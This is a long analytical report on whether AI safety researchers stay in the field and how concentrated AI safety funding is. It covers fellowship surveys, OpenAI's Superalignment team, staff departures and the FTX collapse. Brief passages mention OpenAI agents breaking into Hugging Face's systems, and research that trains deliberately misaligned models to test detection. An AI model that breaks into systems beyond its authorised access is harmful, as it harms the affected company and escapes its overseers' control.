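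The detailed results are also hard to interpret. In a table of 106 replies, about 95% of respondents listed an AI safety organisation as an employer and 81% listed a leading AI company, so at least three-quarters must appear in both categories. The 81% would be 86 people, almost as many as the 90 safety staff McAleese counted across four leading companies. The categories probably cover more than current jobs. MATS is more cautious in its written summary, where it reports 50% to 80% or more of each cohort at a safety nonprofit or business.

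*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids unanswered surveys by using LinkedIn profiles, but it covers only fellows who list their fellowship there. It includes 218 of the 446 MATS fellows. People who have left AI safety have less reason to list the fellowship, so the share of leavers is probably higher among the missing fellows. The author sorted people quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement without a formal definition of AI safety work, and calls the 80% figure directional. About a third of the profiles come from programmes in governance, policy or journalism, so 80% is not a retention rate for technical researchers.

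BlueDot did a more complete follow-up of the 342 people it accepted to its 2022 alignment course, 18 of whom it judged were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched online for all 342, sent them a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time. Because the denominator includes everyone accepted, people who ignored the survey cannot inflate the result. The method may understate the number, since some people's work leaves little trace online.

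BlueDot mostly measured how many people entered the field. The rise from 18 to 123 people in the field does not show how many of the original 18 stayed. Of the 105 extra people, 85 had wanted to work in AI safety before the course began, and BlueDot estimated that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course.

The most recent figure is from MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, which reports that 75% of alumni are in "AI alignment, transparency, and security" and counts 631 participants since late 2021. MATS reported 80% for alumni from before 2025. The difference is not good evidence that retention has fallen, because the newer figure includes recent alumni, who have had less time to find a job.

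### How much the missing replies matter

MATS published enough about its 2024 survey to calculate how far non-response could change the result. The 46% of alumni who replied had a retention rate of 78%, so the survey confirms that 36% of all alumni stayed. Nobody knows from the survey what the other 54% did. If *r* is the share of them who stayed, then:

share of all alumni who stayed = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × *r*

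| Share of non-respondents who stayed | Share of all alumni who stayed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 39%, half the rate among respondents | 57% |
| 78%, the same rate as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Both extremes are unlikely. Some non-respondents had surely stayed, since busy researchers ignore surveys too, but people who have left a field are usually less keen to tell their old training programme about it. A figure between 57% and 78% seems most plausible. In the 2025 survey, 123 of the 446 fellows responded, so a retention rate of 80% among respondents would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 22% to 94% among all fellows.

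MATS's later percentages may be based on better data. When MATS published the 2024 survey, it said it was separately tracing where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% and 75% figures come from that work, non-response affects them less than it affects the survey results.

The surveys also mix people who trained at very different times. Alumni in the 2024 survey had finished about six months to two years earlier. In the 2025 survey, 33 of the 106 people in the table were from the summer 2025 cohort, which was just finishing its main programme. More than 80% of MATS fellows win an extension of 6 to 12 months, so many people who count as "retained" after half a year are still funded as trainees.

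The fellows whose extensions ran in spring 2024, after the winter 2023–24 programme, show how this can make the numbers look too good. Within five months of finishing MATS, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. As of December 2024, 17% had not found employment. Most of the group had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

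Loose definitions add more uncertainty. One alumnus in the 2024 survey was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another was founding a safety company with a product to sell. Two people sorting the same replies could easily disagree about whether either alumnus had stayed in the field.

### A study that would measure retention properly

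A better study would follow everyone who accepted a place on a programme, from the day they accepted. The study team would contact them at fixed intervals, such as six months, one year, two years and five years after the programme ended. Each time, the team would record each person's employer, who paid their salary, when the funding ran out and how much of their time they spent on alignment. The team would look up non-respondents in public sources and publish the number it could not find.

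The researchers would have to settle their definitions before seeing any results. Reporting alignment, wider technical safety, policy, capabilities work and everything else separately would help, because readers disagree about what counts as staying. Two people who did not work for the programme could classify each job independently, and the researchers could report how often the two agreed.

That would be enough to measure retention, but finding out whether a fellowship causes people to stay also requires a comparison group. Applicants who just missed a place are the obvious choice. Mentors ranked the 63 people on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 below the 126 who received offers, so the groups would differ somewhat, but far less than fellows differ from the general public. Assigning the last few places by lottery would make the comparison fairer.

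A single cohort would be too small to give a precise answer. If 75% of the 126 stayed, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. If 60% of the waiting list also ended up in the field, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Pooling three cohorts of that size would reduce that margin to about 8 points. At three cohorts a year, MATS could collect the first-year results within about two years.

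### OpenAI's Superalignment team

No comparable survey follows people who already have jobs in the field. The best-documented case is the Superalignment team, which OpenAI founded in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the team a four-year deadline. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use large amounts of compute to run many copies or improve it. To check that it was safe, the team would judge its work with help from other AI models, search its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them.

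OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it at the end. OpenAI had also promised the compute to superintelligence alignment as a whole rather than to one team, and it expected many teams to contribute.

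About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets. These people said managers routinely refused the team's requests. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a shortage of chips prevented more ambitious work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

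A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That would be well short of 5% a year, though it would fit a promise to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team within the first year.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's struggle for compute started. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined a board vote to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another said the team had struggled from the beginning. Sutskever never went back to work after the dispute, which left the team without the only member influential enough to argue for its share of compute.

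Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was ending the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety that would put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

By August 2024, about 14 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, had left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, gave these figures to Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). That is about 47%, although Obsolete's *End of an Era* later described the loss as more than half.

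Kokotajlo's count is a rough estimate from a critic of the company, but he had worked there for two years and still had friends there. Goldman also named eight people who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo's count excludes staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. It may also understate how much alignment research survived, since he said some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

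### Departures since 2024

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in October 2024, when it disbanded its AGI Readiness team and the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. According to Fortune (2024), his staff moved to other teams. OpenAI had nearly 1,000 more employees than a year earlier, so the remaining AGI safety staff became a much smaller share of the company.

OpenAI's head of safety systems has also changed repeatedly. According to Stan, Johannes Heidecke took over from Lilian Weng in 2024 and left in July 2026, when the company put its safety teams under its research leadership for the second time in less than two years. Saachi Jain then became interim head. In October, the company fired three safety researchers.

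David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned around the same time. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that this approach was no longer careful enough. He argued that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, which use several layers of backup so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

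Anthropic has also had public resignations, though fewer than OpenAI. In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both companies had publicly quit within a week. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Coxon had worked on how to train models, so his departure was a loss to capabilities work and should not be counted among those of safety researchers.

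The reaction inside Anthropic is more informative about retention. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. Both men still worked at Anthropic when they posted, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. Resignations are therefore a poor measure of how many people are unhappy with their employers' approach.

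The evidence on Google DeepMind covers researchers and advanced engineers in general. In the second quarter of 2023, the company hired about twelve of them for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two for every one who left, according to figures from the data firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). The ratios of hires to departures in 2025 were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

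These ratios depend as much on hiring as on retention. Two companies that each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year have the same departure rate, but if one hires 200 people and the other 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22. DeepMind's falling ratio could come from slower hiring, more departures or both.

All 11 people who founded xAI with Elon Musk had left by April 2026, according to TensorFeed. This is weak evidence about safety careers, because the founders were not hired to work on safety and the company has very few safety staff.

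Government institutes have lost people too. The three UK AISI researchers who left to help start Resolution still work on alignment. Another former UK AISI employee, Jay Bailey, is now at Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, and wants to keep working on technical safety. Neither the British nor the American institute seems to have published a retention rate, so it is unclear how typical these four are.

### Company-wide retention

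SignalFire, a venture capital firm, has published retention rates for whole companies. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the rates show the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
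| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

The last column rests on the assumption that staff left at a steady rate. These figures cover all staff, including sales staff and lawyers, and safety researchers might stay longer or leave sooner than average. They also predate Anthropic's flotation in November 2026. Employees who could not easily sell their shares had a reason to stay, and the flotation weakens that reason.

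A company's retention rate can be low even when nobody leaves the field. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. An alignment researcher who made either move would lower the old employer's retention rate but could continue the same research.

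Researchers can also leave the field without changing employers. When OpenAI ended the Superalignment team, 25 staff were reassigned within the company. SignalFire's method would count them all as retained, including any who moved from alignment research to product work. Measuring retention in the field therefore requires tracking what people work on as well as where they work.

### Why people left, and where they went

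| Main reason | Example | What the person did next | Still in AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the employer | Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit | Yes, but not in technical work |
| Blocked research | Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 | Joined Anthropic | Yes, in alignment |
| Founding an organisation | Geoffrey Irving left UK AISI in 2026 | Co-founded Resolution | Yes, in alignment |
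| Policy work | Thomas Larsen left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Founded the Center for AI Policy, then joined the AI Futures Project | Yes, but not in technical work |
| Exhaustion | Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in 2026 | Reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself | Disputed |

Many people had more than one reason for leaving. Leike complained that his team was "struggling for compute" and that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leaders, and he told Goldman that the company discouraged research on the risks of AGI. Blocked research can cause distrust, so assigning each person one reason makes the categories look more distinct than they are.

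Restrictions on publishing also appear in accounts of departures from DeepMind. Former employees told reporters that the laboratory had moved away from open-ended science as Google concentrated on its Gemini models, according to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*. The laboratory has also tightened its rules on publishing commercially sensitive work. Researchers who cannot publish find it harder to prove their ability to their next employer.

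The best-known leavers have not cited pay as their main reason, but this is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because people are more likely to announce a disagreement about principles than a wish for more money. Still, pay is clearly not the only influence on whether people stay. In SignalFire's data, Anthropic had the highest retention and Meta the lowest, even though Anthropic's chief executive was unwilling to match Meta's largest offers. However, Anthropic's rising share price also gave its staff a strong financial reason to stay.

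Exhaustion is probably more common than people say publicly. In a recent survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and people chose whether to take part, so these percentages may be too high for AI safety as a whole. Besides long hours, a possible cause is that people who believe their research could prevent a catastrophe can find it hard to justify resting, especially if their friends and housemates work on the same problem.

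Funding arrangements can add to the strain. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Independent researchers have no manager to reassign them and no paid leave to recover on, so exhaustion is more likely to end their careers than it would be at a large company.

OpenAI's exit terms distorted the record of why people left. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat, OpenAI had never carried it out, and he would fix the paperwork. But the people Kahn interviewed stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares or their jobs. Public statements from that period therefore come disproportionately from people who were willing to risk a lot of money.

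Only some of the people who left OpenAI's alignment work in 2024 clearly left the field. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build very capable AI safely, so whether he stayed in alignment depends on how much of its work is capabilities research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information, later started an investment fund. These people are prominent and have many choices, and less is known about the junior staff who left with them.

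### Moves into AI companies and capabilities work

Few trainees seem to end up in capabilities work. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS first reported that five people, or 7%, had done so. It later removed two who had not completed the programme during the study period and two who had replied after the main survey closed, leaving one person out of 72, or 1.4%. Including the two late replies gives three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because the total excludes other alumni who also replied late.

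*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Some of those 30 may work in policy or security, so the share in capabilities work could be smaller.

Both figures could miss people who now work on capabilities and would rather not tell a safety programme. But for 10% of the 157 MATS alumni to have gone into capabilities work, about 15 of the 85 non-respondents would have had to do so, which is more than ten times the rate among respondents.

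Many more alumni join safety teams at AI companies, and surveys usually count them as staying in the field. MATS says that alumni on those teams generally chose "alignment/control" to describe their work, while some also chose capabilities. One respondent was pausing a doctorate to join Hubinger's Anthropic team, which studies deliberately flawed models. The respondent's reasons included contributing to alignment research, learning how a leading company works and saving money.

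Defenders of such moves argue that the companies control the models that matter most. A researcher inside can study them before release, use far more compute than most nonprofits can afford, and see a successful method go straight into a product. According to Coxon, many people at Anthropic also believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, and that the world is therefore safer if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first. If they are right, even capabilities work at Anthropic could reduce the risk.

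Critics reply that every company can use this argument, but they cannot all be the most responsible. Kokotajlo warned that colleagues and incentives shape employees' opinions, and that "winning the race" is the conclusion employees have most reason to reach. Safety research may also encourage a company to release more capable models by making them seem reliable enough to sell. One reader of the fellowship data asked how many alumni worked for the companies "creating the risks" and in which roles, since a programme that supplied those companies with staff might do more harm than good.

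Kokotajlo's own career does not clearly support either side. He told Goldman that he had learned useful things at OpenAI and probably made a positive difference there, and that his only regret was not leaving sooner.

Weng's reported return to OpenAI is harder to classify. She was its head of safety systems before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab, which she left because of its effect on her health. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that she would work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help create better ones. That sounds like capabilities work, but the Superalignment team had also planned to automate research, in its case on alignment. Whether Weng has left safety depends on what the systems will be for and how much of the work goes into controlling them, and her job description doesn't specify either.

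Much of the disagreement depends on who would take the job otherwise. If a company could easily hire an equally good engineer, a safety researcher who turns it down slows capabilities work very little. If good candidates are scarce, the researcher adds more to the company's progress by joining, but may also improve its safety more than the alternative candidate would. Nobody has data on the people who would have filled these posts. The rest of the field also suffers when an experienced researcher moves into a job with no time for mentoring, because it has too few experienced people to supervise newcomers.

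It also matters whether safety staff can change what a company does. The Superalignment team could not get the compute OpenAI had promised, and its position seems to have depended heavily on one senior person. But safety staff sometimes do have influence. In the week Robinson's resignation became public, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests. People inside the company had to design and run those tests, although outside pressure after that summer's security incidents may have made managers more willing to act on the results.

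## How much does the funding depend on a few donors and on AI share prices?

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of private funding for AI safety in 2025, according to Manifund's figures for thirteen funders, and could supply between 54% and 81% in 2026. Coefficient's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, and most of the new money that fundraisers hope for from 2027 onwards would come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. A fall in the price of those shares could therefore affect many employers of alignment researchers at once.

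### One funder's share

| Funding counted | 2025 | 2026, if most other funders repeat 2025 | 2026, if every forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private funders | 72% | 81% | 54% |
| Private funders and UK AISI | 62% | 76% | 52% |

Both columns for 2026 include the full $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit, but only the £60 million already planned for UK AISI. The apparent fall in Coefficient's share depends heavily on two uncertain forecasts, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy. If the foundation gave nothing and Longview repeated its 2025 total, Coefficient's share of private funding would be 68%, even with every other forecast met.

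Private AI safety funding in 2025 was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equal-sized funders. For 2026, the equivalent number is between 1.5 and 3.0. These figures are one divided by a standard measure of concentration, which squares each funder's share and adds up the squares.

These figures count grantmakers, which outnumber the fortunes behind them. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of the money Coefficient directs, also helped to fund Lightcone Commons, as did Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Some of Coefficient's money comes from other donors. In late 2024 a critic estimated that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied at least 95% of the giving that Coefficient influenced. A member of Coefficient's staff said this was untrue and that his team regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists.

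There are also few people deciding where the money goes. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that there were 30 to 60 worldwide in March. If that many people allocated the $1.85 billion forecast for 2026, each would direct an average of $31 million to $62 million.

A refusal from Coefficient hurts large applicants more than small ones. SFF's main round in 2026 made 115 grants averaging about $550,000, so a project for two or three researchers could apply there instead. Redwood Research, at $35 million a year, would need more than half of that round. Coefficient's staff say they often decline good projects because another team or funder is a better fit, or because they have other priorities that quarter. Other funders may still take a refusal as a bad sign, since few have the staff to investigate for themselves.

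### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field has lost a major donor before. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety and preventing pandemics. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion.

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff chose the largest ones, which totaled $73 million. An open call for applications led to 69 awards worth $26 million. The remaining 168, worth $31 million, came from regrantors, people the fund had given budgets to distribute as they saw fit. By September the fund's commitments had reached about $160 million.

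In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them because much of the money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Anyone who had left a job for a grant that was never paid had lost the job and did not get the money. The fund never published a final account of how much of the $160 million it had paid.

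Grantees who had already received their money might have to return it. American bankruptcy law allows administrators to recover certain payments that a failed company made in its last two years, and the Future Fund was less than nine months old, so all of its grants fell within that period.

| Organisation | Received from FTX | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours | $26.8 million in 2022 | Agreed to repay all of it |
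| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | FTX's administrators asked a court to make it disclose what had become of the money |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong | About $5 million | FTX's administrators went to court to recover it |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Promised to return it |

An organisation that had saved part of its FTX grants could not safely spend that money or rely on it as a reserve, because FTX's administrators wanted it back.

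No other donor replaced the fund. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding, but it also paused most new commitments in the same areas while it decided how far to raise its standards. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered emergency grants of up to $10,000. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had also become poorer just before the fund, the second-largest source of new money, disappeared. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell by nearly two-thirds in 2022, and Open Philanthropy had already cut its planned 2022 giving to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, from $500 million to $350 million.

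The field survived, and Stephen McAleese's count of its technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. His count covers only people at organisations, so it misses independent researchers who lost a grant and left. Effective Ventures broke up, and its projects became separate organisations. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, says the effective altruism movement, which tries to give where it does the most good, has learned not to rely too heavily on one funder (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

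Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, doubts that the lesson lasted and suspects that the field is back to "freewheeling regranting" like that of 2022. He had heard that some groups of friends performed for regrantors in the hope of getting money, and that one regrantor had chosen people they found attractive. The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private to prevent this sort of behaviour, but Austin Chen doubts that secrecy worked, and Manifund, which he founded, publishes its regrantors' names. Young also thinks Open Philanthropy should have paid for investigations of Bankman-Fried and its own donors, however awkward that would have been.

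### Closures without a crash

Alignment researchers can lose their employer while donors are still willing to pay, as happened at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The university's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024. Owain Evans, who had worked on alignment there, now runs a nonprofit in Berkeley.

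The Machine Intelligence Research Institute parted with its agent foundations team in 2024 because its leaders had concluded that technical research was unlikely to succeed in time. They moved the institute towards public communication and policy, and the team's members had to find other support in a speciality with hardly any employers. More donors would not have saved either group of jobs.

### New wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI

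Donations funded by the shares that AI companies' founders, staff and foundations hold could make Coefficient a much smaller part of the field's funding. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, suggests that these shares could create the largest concentration of wealth among effective-altruist donors since FTX.

| Source | Value | Value after an 80% fall | Reserved for alignment |
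|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $75 billion | $15 billion | Nothing announced |
| Pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion | $22 billion | Nothing announced |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI | $130 billion | $26 billion | Nothing announced; about $250 million expected in 2026 for "AI resilience", which includes model safety |

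The Anthropic figures use the company's value at its November 2026 offering, about $1.5 trillion. The OpenAI figure comes from Olson and implies a company value of $500 billion. Investors bought shares at that valuation in late 2025, so the stake may now be worth much more.

Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the 5% requires stockholders' approval, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and Anthropic reached $2.25 trillion, the fund could hold 7%. That 50% rise in the company's value could therefore more than double the value of the fund's stake, from $75 billion to about $158 billion.

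The fund may provide very little money to independent alignment researchers. It will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it won't be subject to the rule that American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Anthropic says it might, for example, use the money to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund won't pay for Anthropic's own safety research, because that work also has commercial value.

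Employees' donations could matter more. Anthropic matches gifts of equity with its own shares, and about half of its staff take part. For early hires it offered three shares for every one given, so an employee who donated $1 million could send $4 million to charity. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, which have no legal deadline for passing the money on. A laboratory that hires now in expectation of these gifts is guessing at both the share price and when the money will arrive.

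Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all philanthropy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, put the figure at roughly $40 billion if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. If 2.5% of Berger's figure went to AI safety, it would equal the total Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026.

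Nobody has promised that 2.5%. Global health and animal charities are also seeking donations from the same employees, and at least one Anthropic founder plans to give to a federal savings scheme for children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

### If AI shares crashed

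In October 2026 Chen asked people who know the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% from the chatbot Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. This is very weak evidence for any particular number, but large falls are common in this industry. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 60% at one point in 2022. *Wall St. Bloodbath; VC round parties; UK Budget hangovers* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the large technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value in late October 2026 because of doubts about the cost of AI data centres, a fall that included Alphabet's worst day ever.

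Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of their wealth in AI, but their exact holdings are not public. Bass (2026), a blogger hostile to Anthropic, says that Good Ventures owns $7.7 billion of the company's stock, up from $500 million in early 2025, and that the stake makes up most of its portfolio. If he is right, the stake is worth nearly as much as all the money Coefficient has directed since 2014. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and his wife has confirmed only that the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, without naming it.

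A simple model shows why the exposure matters. Suppose AI shares fall by 80% and, because investors sell other things too, the rest of a donor's wealth falls by 30%. If *a* is the share of the donor's wealth in AI companies, then:

share of wealth lost = 0.8 × *a* + 0.3 × (1 − *a*)

| Share of wealth in AI companies | Share of wealth lost | What a $1 billion yearly budget becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | $650 million |
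| 50% | 55% | $450 million |
| 90% | 75% | $250 million |

The last column assumes that the donor keeps giving the same fraction of their wealth, but many donors could afford to give a larger fraction for a few years. An 80% fall from the offering price would leave Anthropic worth about $300 billion, less than the $380 billion at which it raised money in February 2026. Its early investors would still be far richer than they were in 2024. The pledges and stake in the earlier table would be worth about $63 billion, more than thirty times the private funding expected for AI safety in 2026.

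Donors would probably still have enough money to keep the field going. Organisations that expanded during the boom would be at greater risk. A funder whose wealth had halved might reasonably offer Redwood half as much when its current grant ends.

Company safety teams could shrink at the same time. In the technology downturn of 2022 and 2023, Twitter cut its machine learning ethics team, and Microsoft cut its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 layoffs. Neither team did alignment research, so the comparison is imperfect, but both companies cut staff whose work did not directly bring in revenue. If safety teams were cut too, newcomers would have to compete with laid-off researchers for jobs at nonprofits whose own grants were shrinking.

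They would also have smaller savings to live on. The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026) reports that staff ask their wealth advisers at nearly every meeting how a bubble would affect their money, and that many are spreading it across other investments. Those who do this before a crash could still afford to donate or work for a low salary afterward.

### Would money matter less after a crash?

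Someone who answered Chen's questions suggested that a crash might be fine, because funding matters much less if AI has stalled. Another pointed out that systems able to improve themselves would then be further away. If the danger arrives ten years later than people feared, a funding shortfall in 2028 does less harm.

The argument works only if share prices fall because progress has stopped, and they can fall for many other reasons. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002 while internet use kept growing. Nvidia's shares hit their 2022 low about six weeks before ChatGPT was released. Companies might build extremely capable AI and fail to profit from it because cheap rivals force prices down. Chen also raised the possibility that the government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Donors who hold Anthropic shares would then lose their money while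 AI development continued elsewhere, perhaps at a company with fewer safety staff.

Alignment research would still be worth funding if AI progress really stalled, because theoretical work can take years and a stall would give it time to catch up. That would be harder if the field shrank in the meantime, since researchers who leave for other careers may not return, and training a replacement through a doctorate takes four years or more.

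Lower costs would offset part of the lost funding. AI companies would bid up salaries less, and compute might be cheaper. If the yearly cost of a researcher fell from $500,000 to $350,000, a 55% cut in funding would reduce the number of researchers by only 36%. Governments might not make up the rest, because people who had warned about powerful AI could look like alarmists after a crash, and ministers would find it easier to spend the money on something else.

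The same reasoning applies to whether donors should hold AI shares. Some defend holding them as a hedge, because donors' wealth then grows fastest when AI advances fastest and safety research is most needed. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to half of it, a donor who held only AI shares would end up with about ten times as much as one who had switched to an index fund at the start. The hedge fails if share prices collapse while AI keeps advancing.

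### Paying for research that judges AI companies

Holding AI shares also creates a conflict of interest. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood's money comes from Coefficient, whose donors had invested in Anthropic, a direct rival of OpenAI. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

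Bass makes a much stronger claim. He says that METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, depends on funders whose wealth is mostly Anthropic stock, so harming the company would put METR's own funding at risk. He also says that the same funders pay for journalism about the dangers of AI, and that this coverage makes Anthropic's products look powerful and creates demand for regulators drawn from the same circle. He has called for a congressional investigation. *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the allegation had drawn nearly six million views on X by 19 September, helped by a repost from the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

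Parts of this are plausible. Moskovitz did invest early in Anthropic, and the company has personal ties to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he and Tuna fund. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Moving the stake to a nonprofit stops Moskovitz and Tuna from profiting personally, but a foundation that owns Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the price rises. That could bias someone who cares about their charitable work as easily as private gain could.

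Bass overstates his evidence when he says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. For his claim to hold, Anthropic's share price would have to affect Good Ventures' wealth, that wealth would have to affect METR's budget, and METR's staff would have to soften their findings as a result. The first step is clearly true if Good Ventures holds the stock, but Bass gives no example of METR's staff softening their findings.

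Some grantees do harshly criticize Anthropic in public. The Center for AI Safety, which received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, led a statement about the severe risks of Anthropic's work and released it the day before the company went public. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This counts against the idea that funding keeps grantees quiet, but it does not refute Bass, whose theory also predicts loud warnings about AI. Because his theory predicts both gentle evaluations and harsh criticism, it is very hard to test by looking at what grantees publish.

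Comparing evaluators by who pays them would be a better test. If those funded by Anthropic's investors consistently rated the company more highly than others did, that would support Bass's argument. The Future of Life Institute is one example against it. The institute got most of its wealth from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, yet it gave Anthropic the best grade of any company it assessed in 2025.

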